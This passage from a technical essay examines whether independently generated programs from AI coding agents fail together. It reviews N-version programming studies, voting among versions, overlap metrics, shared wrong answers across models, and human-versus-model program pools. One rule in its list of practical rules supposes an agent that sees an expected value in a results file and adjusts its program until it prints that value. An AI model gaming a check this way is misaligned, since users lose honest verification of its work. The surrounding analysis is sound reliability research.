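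These shares exclude every pair with a version that never failed, because the correlation is undefined for such pairs. There were 761 cross-language pairs altogether, so about one in nine failed identically.

Such overlaps are consistent with the conclusion that Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) drew from the students' faults, that minor changes in how programs are developed would do little to prevent correlated failures. But the shared mistake was avoidable. None of the 11 admitted Codex versions failed on any input, while every other harness produced at least one version that did.

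### The circle through three points

The 419 shared failures come from a mistake about circles. The ninth of the specification's 15 conditions is true if some set of three radar points, spaced a given number of positions apart in the list, can't fit inside or on a circle of a given radius. The fourteenth includes the same test and also checks for three points that do fit inside or on a circle of a different radius.

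To decide whether three points fit, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form an acute triangle. But if the triangle has an obtuse angle, the circle through all three points is larger than necessary, because the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter and the third point lies inside it.

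The points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2) form a triangle with an obtuse angle at the third point. The longest side is 8, so a circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0) passes through the first two points. It also contains the third, which is 2 from the centre. The circle through all three points has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5. If the specified radius is 4.5, the points fit inside a circle of that size, but a program that calculates the circle through all three will report that they don't.

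The error grows as the triangle flattens:

| Third point | Radius of smallest enclosing circle | Radius of circle through all three |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4), a right angle | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 5 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 8.5 |
| (4, 0.1) | 4 | about 80 |

Ron and colleagues print part of a Pascal version by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that makes this mistake. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter, which is necessary but not sufficient. For example, three points 8 apart from each other pass this check for a radius of 4.5, but they need a radius of about 4.6. The program then calculates the circle through the three points, which is correct in such cases but gives too large a radius for obtuse triangles, where the right radius is half the longest side.

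Obtuse triangles are common, yet the mistake changed the output on only about one input in 2,400. One reason is the error masking that Bishop described: a single large triangle makes the ninth condition true, whether or not the program misjudges a smaller one. Masking may also explain why the mistake didn't show up in the second condition, which applies the same test to three consecutive points. Because of the required spacing, the ninth condition has fewer sets to test than the second, so there are fewer chances for a large triangle to hide the error.

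A version with this mistake had about a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases. A user comparing it with a correct version would need about 7,150 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a mismatch.

### Two ways to measure an angle

The two versions that failed on the same ten inputs both came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their failures involve the third and tenth conditions, which ask whether three points form an angle that differs from a straight line by more than a given amount, ε. In radians, a straight line is π, so the condition is true if

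angle < π − ε or angle > π + ε.

Three points define two angles, one for each direction of rotation from one side to the other, which add up to 2π. According to the specification's glossary, either can be used. This is correct in exact arithmetic, because one angle is below π − ε exactly when the other is above π + ε.

But the specification also tells programmers to compare real numbers to six significant digits. Six digits give a finer comparison for small numbers than for large ones, so the choice of angle can change the answer. Suppose ε is 2.2 and the smaller angle is 0.941591:

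| Angle used | Value | Threshold | After keeping six digits | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.9415910 | 0.9415927 | 0.941591 is less than 0.941593 | true |
| Larger | 5.3415943 | 5.3415927 | both are 5.34159 | false |

The oracle used the smaller angle and the two Gemini versions used the larger one. This is another form of the consistent comparison problem. The specification explicitly allows either angle, so it is hard to call the Gemini versions wrong. If the oracle had used the larger angle, they would have passed on these inputs and versions that used the smaller angle would have failed.

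### Faults in the specification and in the programs

Ron and colleagues list as a contribution the finding that most errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis doesn't support this for the circle mistake. The text Knight and Leveson gave their students calls for a test of whether the points "cannot all be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius. Eighteen versions wrongly required the points to lie on the circle's edge, which accounts for 419 of the 429 coincident failures. The other ten came from an error in the specification, which describes two methods as equivalent although its comparison rule makes them differ.

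A clear specification can still be hard to follow. A warning about obtuse triangles would probably have prevented most of the shared failures, but only an author who already expected the mistake would have added one.

Most of the faults that appeared in only one version were ordinary slips. One program used a wrong formula for the radius of a circle, and some skipped checks that the specification states explicitly, such as the minimum number of points. The seventh condition measures how far points lie from "the line joining the first and last", and one program measured the distance to the segment between those two points instead of to the full line. Whether this is a fault is more debatable, because a line joining two points ends at them in everyday English, though not in geometry.

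### What a vote among three versions gained

Ron and colleagues also tested voting. They used the failure records to calculate how every possible group of three versions would have performed if a group failed whenever two of its versions failed on the same input. On average, single versions failed on 387 inputs and groups of three failed on 131. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

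The drop in average failures from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups depends heavily on one bad version, which had 10,469 failures, 56% of all failures by single versions. Without it, the averages would be about 173 and 123, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%. That version had only about a 12% chance of passing the acceptance test, so it would probably have failed on a different draw of 200 cases and been excluded before the voting began.

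The median is zero failures both for single versions and for groups, and the share that never failed rises only from 56% to 68%. The breakdown above explains why. There are 17,296 possible groups:

| Group contains | Number of groups | Failures in each |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three versions with the circle mistake | 5,406 | 419 |
| Both Gemini versions with the other angle | 46 | 10 |
| Neither combination | 11,844 | 0 |

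Voting did little against the circle mistake, the fault that mattered most. A single version chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of containing it. In a group of three, there is a 31% chance that at least two versions contain it, which makes the majority answer wrong.

Voting protected against faults that only one version had. The worst version failed alone on about 10,000 inputs, and any two others would have outvoted it on all of them. No group failed on more than 419 inputs. Someone who can't tell in advance which programs are good may value that protection more than the lower average. In hindsight, any single Codex version would have done better than the average group.

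Voting brought a much larger improvement in 1986. Knight and Leveson report that the average failure rate fell from 0.07% for one version to 0.004% for three, a factor of about 17. The students had made more kinds of mistakes, and no single mistake affected such a large share of the programs.

A user who investigates mismatches would also do better than one who accepts a majority. If one version contains the circle mistake, a second version chosen at random from the other 47 has a 64% chance of lacking it. In that case, comparing the two on enough inputs would expose the mistake.

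### Are agents more independent than students?

In 2026, two or more versions failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts. In 1986 the ratio was 9.9. The comparison seems to favour the agents, but counting shared failures by pairs of versions reverses the result:

| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, expected | 127 | 115 |
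| Inputs on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Ratio | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Shared failures over all pairs, expected | 128 | 116 |
| Shared failures over all pairs, observed | 4,550 | about 64,100 |
| Ratio | 36 | about 550 |
| Most versions failing on one input | 8 | 18 |

The first ratio counts an input once, whether two versions fail on it or 18. The second counts every pair of versions that fail on the same input, so two failing versions count as one shared failure and 18 count as 153. The students' shared failures covered more inputs, while the agents' were concentrated on a few inputs where over a third of the versions failed.

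Neither ratio can be used to rank the two populations. The number of coincidences expected by chance depends on how many versions there are and how often each fails, so the ratio can change even if the shared mistake doesn't. Ron and colleagues' results for each language show this. Two or more versions failed together on exactly 419 inputs in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, but the ratio was 155 for the 13 Pascal versions, 85 for the 17 Rust versions and 17 for the 18 Python versions. Shape of Code calculates somewhat higher expected numbers for each language, but the observed numbers are still far above them.

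The ratio also rises as failures become rarer. Two versions that fail on exactly the same tenth of all inputs fail together ten times as often as independence predicts. If they fail on exactly the same thousandth, the ratio is a thousand, though both pairs are equally useless as a check.

One outlier can change the ranking. The worst 2026 version raises the number of coincidences expected by chance but adds none to the number observed, because the other 17 versions with the circle mistake already fail together on those inputs. Without that version, the expected number falls from 115 to about 31, and the ratio of observed to expected coincidences rises from 3.7 to about 14. Removing the worst 1986 version would also raise the 1986 ratio, to 33 at most.

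The probability that a second version fails when one does is easier to interpret. When one of the agents' versions failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the students' versions. The agents' worst version also lowers this figure, because most of its failures were unshared. Without that version, the agents' figure would be about 30%.

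The agents look less independent by this measure, but nearly all of the evidence comes from one geometrical mistake. Testing on a million inputs measured very precisely how often that mistake causes a failure, but not how often agents would share mistakes in a different program. If the task hadn't involved circles, the 48 versions might have shared almost no mistakes.

The task may also have been in the agents' training data. The University of Utah's *Launch Interceptor Program* is a handout derived from the 1986 specification, and KTH, where Ron and Monperrus work, set the same program as coursework in *Assignment #1* (2021). Solutions are public too, including daDevBoat's *Decide*, which follows a version of the specification that Monperrus helped adapt. If the models learned from such solutions, they may have written more correct programs than they would for an unfamiliar task, or copied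 a common mistake. Knight and Leveson's students could consult textbooks but had no archive of finished solutions.

Ron and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each combination of harness, model and language only once. Their results therefore cover a mix of agents and can't show how much two samples from the same agent differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the circle mistake in its one Pascal program, but one attempt isn't enough to estimate how often it would repeat it.

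## What changing the sample, prompt, language or model achieves

To get a second version, a user can draw another sample from the same model, reword the prompt, ask for a different programming language or switch to a different model. Each change removes some, but not all, of the things that could cause the same mistake in both versions.

### What two versions can share

Two versions written by models always share the specification. They may also share the wording of the prompt around it, the context (anything else the session can read, such as earlier messages and files), the libraries they call, and the models' training data. If they come from the same model, they also share its weights, the numbers set in training that it uses to calculate its output. The table applies when the user makes one change at a time and always starts a new session.

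| | New sample | New prompt | New language | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Prompt wording | kept | removed | nearly all kept | kept |
| Context | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| Libraries | may differ | may differ | mostly removed | may differ |
| Training data | kept | kept | partly removed | partly removed |
| Weights | kept | kept | kept | removed |

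If the reaction-time instructions say 18 where the researcher meant 21, all four changes leave the error in place.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions when the answers were sampled independently. A link appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Worked examples in a prompt can therefore affect every implementation written from it.

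Changing the language forces a change of libraries, but the two libraries may rely on the same code. R and Python's NumPy, for instance, can both use the LAPACK library for matrix calculations. The model also draws on different training examples when it writes Rust instead of Python, but a misunderstanding of geometry can produce the same error in both languages, as it did with the circle.

Different models may still have learned from much of the same public text. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model ancestry among the things their versions had in common.

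### Showing the second writer the first program

A new sample is less likely to be a separate attempt if the model can see the first program. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured this with small coding models on 378 short Python tasks. When a program failed its tests, Verma sent the original request again, either alone or with the failed program and a note that it was wrong. Models that saw the failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they received only the request.

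Seeing the failed program also made the smaller models less successful. After up to eight retries, the smallest Qwen model had solved 74.9% of the tasks when given only the request and 68.8% when also shown its failed program. For the largest Qwen model, with seven billion parameters, the difference was too small to be significant. Adding solved examples of other tasks made no measurable difference, so the length of the prompt alone doesn't explain the effect.

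*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) found a similar pattern in computer-checked mathematical proofs. A Qwen model repeated an earlier failed proof character for character in 66–78% of attempts when it could see that proof, and in at most 0.4% when it couldn't. The experiment used only 11 problems per model, and problems that took many attempts count for more in these figures.

The models in both experiments had evidence that the earlier attempt was wrong. A model given a program with no sign of error has even less reason to depart from it. Neither experiment used a large current model, which might be better at starting over.

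In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to separate the effect of a fresh session from the effect of a different model, though for reviewing work rather than reimplementing it. Models looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Opus reviewed about as well in the original conversation as in a fresh one. Two fresh Opus reviews found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

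### Rules for keeping versions separate

These results, and the ways in which coding agents obtain information, suggest some practical rules:

- Start each version in a new session, with no earlier messages and with any memory of past sessions switched off.
- Keep the first program, its output, its tests and its change history where the second agent can't open them. An agent that finds 443.3 in a results file may adjust its program until it prints 443.3.
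- Give both writers the original specification, word for word. If a model summarises the task after reading the first program, the summary may say "after removing incomplete rows", and the faulty cleaning step will reach the second version through the prompt.
- Send every correction to the specification to all the writers, without describing how another version handles the point.
- Let each writer test and finish its version before anyone compares outputs. If one agent then revises its program to agree with the other, the new match is not evidence that the result is right, and a further check needs a new version.
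- Find out which model each product runs, because two products can use the same one.
- Save everything that each session received and produced. Song had to discard one run because most of its supposed review findings also appeared inside the script that had saved them, so nobody could confirm that they were unedited model output.

A person who writes the second version also needs to work without seeing the first program. Someone who has read it, even just to see roughly how it works, may not notice that the instructions never included the cleaning step.

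### Failures on 224 contest problems

Nogueira and colleagues compared the effects of changing the model, language and prompt on the same 224 programming-contest problems. They asked 12 models for solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompting styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They took five samples for each combination, which gave 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in all.

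They first discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40.2% passed every test, and 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other. The overlap results concern this last group, because a program that passed every test can't have failures in common with another program.

For two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the number of shared failures expected by chance is E = F₁ × F₂ / T. The overlap score compares this with the observed number, O:

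Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)).

V is the variance of the number of shared failures if each program's failures are randomly distributed across the tests. A score of 0 means the two programs share as many failures as expected by chance, and a positive score means they share more.

Suppose two programs each fail four of ten tests. By chance they would share 1.6 failures, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

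| Tests that both programs fail | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3 |

On ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests always score √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. That is 3 for ten tests, so the average was at least two thirds of the maximum. On average across the problems, 65.9% of pairs had significantly more overlap than chance at the 5% level.

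Changing the model had the largest effect, but a modest one. Pairs of programs from different models scored 0.36 lower on average than pairs from the same model. Changing the prompt lowered the score by only 0.03. The effect of changing the language was between these two and was clearest for Python. Pairs of Python programs scored 2.34, while pairs of one Python and one Java program scored 1.88.

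The prompts had little effect on the text of the programs either. Nogueira and colleagues measured textual and structural similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. In C++, similarity averaged 0.76 between programs from the same model and 0.55 between programs from different models, while using the same prompt instead of different ones raised similarity by 0.02–0.03.

On boundary cases, the average overlap score rose to 3.39 and the share of pairs above chance rose to 71.78%. Some of this rise comes from having about twice as many boundary cases as ordinary tests, which raises the maximum score to about 4.4 and makes a given amount of overlap easier to detect. The score therefore doesn't measure how much more strongly failures coincide on boundary cases.

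The score also assumes that all tests are equally hard. Suppose every program passes five of the ten tests and fails four of the other five, chosen at random. Two such programs share 3.2 failures on average, which gives a score of 2.0, almost exactly the average Nogueira and colleagues observed. Programs can therefore score this high without any shared fault if some inputs are harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

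### What three versions gained

Nogueira and colleagues then drew groups of three programs and took a majority vote on each test. A group solved a problem only if at least two of its programs passed every test, though not necessarily the same two each time. To see how much the overlap cost, they calculated redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually achieved:

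effectiveness = (success of the vote − average success of single versions) / (success expected under independence − average success of single versions).

If single versions solve 80% of problems and voting would solve 90% under independence, the expected gain is 10 percentage points. If the real groups solve 84%, they achieve 4 of those 10 points, so the effectiveness is 0.4. The success rate expected under independence is calculated from the programs' failure rates. For example, if three programs each fail one test in ten, at least two pass any given test with probability 0.972, and the probability that at least two pass each of ten tests is 0.972¹⁰, or about 75%.

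The overall effectiveness for groups of three was 0.43.

| | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

All 12 models gained more from being grouped with other models than with more of their own samples. A group with two samples from one model and one from another counts as "different" here, so groups of three different models might do better than 0.44.

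The figure of 0.27 for a single model is also relevant to a simpler option, keeping the model and changing the language. If Nogueira and colleagues drew the groups at random, nearly all the single-model groups already contained more than one language, yet they gained little. The published figures don't compare single-language and mixed-language groups within one model, but they give little reason to expect much from a Rust version by the model that wrote the Python one.

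No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had a reliability of 0.98 alone, while groups drawn from GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest pair, reached 0.97. Across all models, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one version to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. A user who investigates mismatches instead of voting could still catch some of GPT-OSS's mistakes by comparing its output with a weaker model's.

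These reliability levels are hard to reconcile with the other results. A version is supposed to count as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test, but 40.2% of all programs did so, or about 68% of those left after the basic tests, rather than 88%. Averaging over problems instead of programs might explain part of the gap. The comparisons between kinds of groups therefore deserve more weight than the levels.

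### Different failures with one cause

Test results can't show whether two programs contain the same mistake, so Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, the program must determine whether equal values on a grid are connected. The 34 faulty programs for it failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two models wrote half of the 34.

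Such programs add less diversity to a majority vote than they appear to, because several may fail together on new inputs. Comparing two of them can still reveal the shared misunderstanding on any input where only one fails.

In another problem, many programs repeated a calculation K times instead of using a single formula, and they ran out of time when K was large. Of the 254 programs with this fault, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest ones. In a third problem, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory. Both faults count as shared failures in the overlap score, but a program that times out or crashes gives no result that could be mistaken for agreement.

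The choice of problems limits how far the results apply. Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 problems and dropped 824 as too hard, 342 as too easy and 255 because the human solutions were short. Most programs fail together on very hard problems. Failures are rare on easy problems, and the study can't show whether they coincide. A routine calculation given to a strong model is usually closer to the easy problems.

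The 12 models were also mostly small or inexpensive. The strongest included GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-v3.2, and none was among the largest models available in 2026. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because their specifications are clear and allow only one correct behaviour. They may be right about misunderstandings of the specification, but two versions of a longer program also have more places to differ.

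### Wrong answers that models share

Studies of question answering cover many more models than studies of programs do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, on average | Expected from random choice |
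|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Changing the company helped only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two models, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different sources of error.

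Wrong answers can be expected to match more often than random choice would produce, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so investigating every disagreement among the 15 would have missed errors on at most 1.6% of the questions, but it would have meant investigating a great many.

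Most calculations produce numbers rather than a choice among options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and split each error into the model's average error on the question and the sample's deviation from that average. The deviations were independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. Drawing more samples therefore cancels the deviations but not the average error, much of which other models share. Models of the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

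In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models share errors. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. They then measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, because texts with common patterns compress well together. They corrected for the frequency of individual characters by repeating the measurement on scrambled copies of the answers.

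Tieman and Markou then tested the models on ten sets of questions, none of which involved writing code. Pairs of models whose answers had fewer patterns in common gave fewer identical wrong answers, after they adjusted for accuracy, similarity of meaning and how likely other models were to give each wrong answer. The correlation between difference in patterns and shared errors averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten sets. Differences in the answers' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors.

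A correlation of −0.216 explains only about 5% of the variation, so it would be a weak guide to choosing a particular pair. Even the pairs that differed most shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a group more reliable.

### Why stronger models look both more and less alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer of their failures with other models. These findings can both be true because they concern different parts of the chance that a second model repeats an error:

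P(same wrong answer, given that the first is wrong) = P(second is wrong, given that the first is wrong) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong).

Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs fail on the same tests, which is closer to the first factor on the right. Kim and colleagues measured the second factor. Invented figures for 100 questions show how the two can move in opposite directions:

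| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Questions both get wrong | 25 | 4 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer | 10 | 3 |
| Second is wrong, given that the first is wrong | 63% | 40% |
| Same answer, given that both are wrong | 40% | 75% |
| Same wrong answer, given that the first is wrong | 25% | 30% |

The strong models are less likely than the weaker pair to both be wrong, but when they are, they are slightly more likely to give the same wrong answer. Comparing the strong models' answers would miss three errors, against ten for the weaker pair, so their matches are more reliable.

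The studies also compared different pairs of models. Most of the 12 models Nogueira and colleagues tested were weak, so a strong model's average score came mainly from pairs with weaker partners. The pair with the least overlap, at 0.80, was GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model of middling accuracy. Strong models avoid simple mistakes that weak ones make, such as the slow loop, and this alone makes a strong and a weak model look different. When Nogueira and colleagues combined two strong models, voting was only moderately effective, which fits better with Kim and colleagues' finding.

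Mistakes in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 questions and two models both answer all of them correctly. The study will record 20 identical errors. If both models also get 280 other questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer to half of them, the measured agreement is 160 out of 300, or 53%. For two better models that both get only 40 other questions wrong, it is 40 out of 60, or 67%, even though they also give the same wrong answer to half of those questions.

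### Rewriting a program into proven equivalents

A model can also produce a new version by rewriting an existing program. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this to protect software against compiler faults like those Csmith found. Differently written code may not trigger the same faults.

The tool takes a short function written in C and prompts GPT-4o to write variants in C or Go. It discards those that don't compile or that fail the project's tests. A separate program then tries to prove that each remaining variant gives the same output as the original for every input. The tool combines the original and the proven variants into one program, which runs them all and stops if any two outputs differ.

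In a trial on 30 functions from widely used software, the model wrote 600 variants. The detailed results report proofs for 170 of them, although the introduction gives 234. Many others passed the tests but were not proved, in some cases only because the checker couldn't process the code. One variant that passed its tests returned 7,235,012,610 for a pair of inputs for which the original returned 13,398,943,041,538.

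The tool caught all three Clang compiler faults that the researchers tried. In each case the original function gave a wrong result, the variants did not trigger the fault, and the combined program stopped instead of continuing with the wrong value. The proof compares the code at an intermediate stage of compilation, so the tool guards against faults in the later stages, where the compiler optimises the code and produces machine instructions.

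This method can't find a mistake in the original program, because the original defines what counts as correct. If the original deletes every row with an empty cell, a proven variant must delete those rows too. A variant that kept participant C and calculated the right mean of 465 would fail the proof, and the tool would throw it away.

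## Human programs, model programs and mixed pairs

Programming contest archives hold programs that thousands of people have written for the same small task. Almeida and colleagues took three tasks from one such archive, the UVa Online Judge, a website that automatically tests submitted programs. They used human submissions from before language models were in common use, and had 14 models write programs from the same specifications in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

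The first task, 3n+1, uses sequences in which an even number is followed by its half, and an odd number by three times itself plus one, until the sequence reaches 1. The sequence that starts from 22 has 16 numbers. The program receives two numbers, i and j, and reports the length of the longest sequence that starts from any whole number between them. In Factors and Factorials, the program counts how often each prime number occurs in the factorisation of N!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. In Factovisors, it determines whether m divides n!.

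Almeida and colleagues discarded every program that failed on all inputs, then kept each person's first remaining program in each language. They separated five commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models all date from 2024 or earlier.

| Task | Inputs | Human programs | Commercial models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
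| 3n+1 | 5,000 | 15,295 (52% never failed) | 5,919 (96%) | 11,933 (49%) |
| Factors and Factorials | 99 | 2,840 (74%) | 4,244 (12%) | 2,141 (32%) |
| Factovisors | 5,000 | 935 (59%) | 5,382 (76%) | 10,881 (16%) |

### The improvement ratio

The method comes from van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, who analysed 36,123 human programs for 3n+1 and 89,402 for sixty other tasks. They measured what a second program adds with the ratio

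R = mean failure rate of single programs / mean failure rate of 1-out-of-2 pairs.

R is also 1 divided by the chance that a second program fails on an input where the first failed. An R of 100 means that the second program fails on 1% of those inputs. If failures are independent, R equals 1 divided by the mean failure rate, so programs that fail on 1% of inputs would have an R of 100.

Suppose a pool has four programs, each run on ten inputs. Program A fails on inputs 1 and 2, B fails on inputs 2 and 3, and C and D never fail. The mean failure rate is 10%, so if failures were independent, R would be 10. There are 16 ways to draw two programs if the same one can be drawn twice. A drawn with itself fails on 20% of inputs, as does B with itself, while A with B and B with A each fail on 10%. The other 12 draws never fail. The mean failure rate for pairs is 0.6 / 16, or 3.75%, so R is 2.7. If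 the same program can't be drawn twice, there are 12 possible draws and only two can fail, so the mean falls to 1.7% and R rises to 6.

Pairing a program with itself makes little difference in a pool with many faulty programs, but a great deal when few are left.

### Filtering the pools

R depends on how reliable the programs are, so a fair comparison needs pools with the same mean failure rate. Both studies removed the least reliable programs first and recalculated R as the mean failure rate fell. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008), the thesis that includes the earlier study, unreliable human programs failed almost independently. As the pools became more reliable, R levelled off at around 100 on average, though it varied widely between tasks.

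Sometimes the result depended on one hard input. In a task about the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the benefit of pairing disappeared because the most reliable faulty programs all failed on 9375. The Online Judge accepted both 3 and 8 as the answer for that input, so van der Meulen had to write a program to find the right one.

Almeida and colleagues filtered their pools much further, down to mean failure rates as low as 1 in 10 million. A program that fails on one of 5,000 inputs has a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, so a pool reaches such a low mean only when nearly all its programs are perfect. R then depends mostly on the number of perfect programs. If a pool of N programs contains one faulty program, both members of a pair can fail only if that program is drawn twice. The second draw repeats it with probability 1/N, so R is N.

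The published ratios fit this closely:

| Pool | Perfect programs | R at the reliable end |
|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, models | 11,503 | about 11,500 |
| 3n+1, models, C++ only | 3,848 | 3,850 |
| Factors and Factorials, people | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| Factors and Factorials, models | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, people, C only | 896 | 897 |
| Factors and Factorials, models, C only | 383 | 384 |

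Such ratios also rest on very few failures. On 3n+1, Almeida and colleagues report an R of about 11,500 for models and 1,900 for people at a mean failure rate of 1 in 10 million. At that rate, running about 8,000 human programs on 5,000 inputs, or 40 million runs, produces about four failures, and running the model programs produces about six. Almeida and colleagues urge caution here because a single remaining type of fault can dominate a nearly perfect pool and inflate the ratio.

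### The results for each task

On 3n+1, the models' advantage also appears in less extreme pools. At a mean failure rate of 1 in 10,000, R was 3,344.5 for models and 168.1 for people. So when one program failed, a second from the same pool also failed about 0.03% of the time for models and 0.6% for people. If failures were independent, the rate would be 0.01%. These rates are based on thousands of failures, although a few kinds of fault may have caused most of them.

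On Factors and Factorials, pairing helped model programs more at moderate failure rates and human programs more at low ones, where R was 2,093 for human pairs and 1,206 for model pairs. The table shows that human pairs led there only because more human programs were perfect, so the lead isn't evidence that the remaining human faults were more diverse.

For Factovisors, neither people nor models had the higher R at both failure rates. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, R was 212 for people and 119 for models. At 1 in a million, it was 330 for people and 657 for models. The human figures are again based on few failures, about 27 at the first rate and three at the second.

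Both populations stayed below the independence line on all three tasks. In the most reliable pools this was almost inevitable, because R can't exceed the number of programs when a program can be paired with itself. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, independence predicts an R of 100,000, but R in a pool of about 2,000 programs can't exceed about 2,000, even if no two different programs ever fail together. The shortfall in less reliable pools is therefore better evidence of shared difficulty.

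Models do surprisingly badly on Factors and Factorials. Almeida and colleagues report that more than 90% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were partly wrong, and suggest that output formatting may be the cause. The Online Judge specification requires each number to take up three characters, with at most fifteen counts on a line, and the output must match the example exactly. A program that calculates everything correctly but doesn't pad N to three characters would be right only for N = 100 and fail on the other 98 inputs, the same number that were hard for the commercial models. The match doesn't prove that padding was the problem, but a researcher comparing two calculations would not count missing spaces as an error. Van der Meulen compared only the numbers in the 3n+1 outputs, which avoids this problem.

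### Which inputs were hard

Almeida and colleagues also estimated each input's difficulty from the share of programs that failed on it. They called an input hard if more than 20% failed, medium if 5–20% did, and low-difficulty otherwise.

| Task | People | Commercial models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 3,725 hard | all 5,000 low | 3,725 hard |
| Factors and Factorials | 81 medium, 14 low | 98 hard | all 99 hard |
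| Factovisors | 3,926 medium | 4,128 low | 4,982 hard |

The number 3,725 is how many of the 5,000 inputs have i larger than j. The inputs combined every i from 1 to 100 with every j from 1 to 50. A program that counts upwards from i to j never starts counting on these 3,725 inputs. The specification asks about the numbers between i and j without stating which is larger, so the program has to swap them or count down. Van der Meulen found no swap in a third of the first submissions he classified. The choice of inputs gave this fault great weight, since i would be larger in only 49% of cases if both numbers ran from 1 to 50.

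On these inputs, about 43% of human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of programs from commercial models. Two human programs would therefore both fail about 18% of the time (0.43²), a human program and a commercial model's program about 1.1%, and two programs from commercial models about 0.06%. Before filtering, a mixed pair is much safer than two human programs but less safe than two programs from commercial models.

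Van der Meulen's classification of the faults shows how often comparing outputs would have revealed the missing or faulty swap. Among programs with the four most common forms of this fault that fail whenever i is larger, 3,114 gave a length of 0, 541 gave 1, 145 gave −1, and 640 printed i and j in the wrong order. Two of these programs drawn at random would print the same wrong output about 53% of the time. In the other 47% of cases, comparing their outputs would reveal an error even though both programs had failed.

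### Pairing a person with a model

Mixed pairs usually had the highest R once Almeida and colleagues had matched the failure rates of the two pools:

| Task and mean failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

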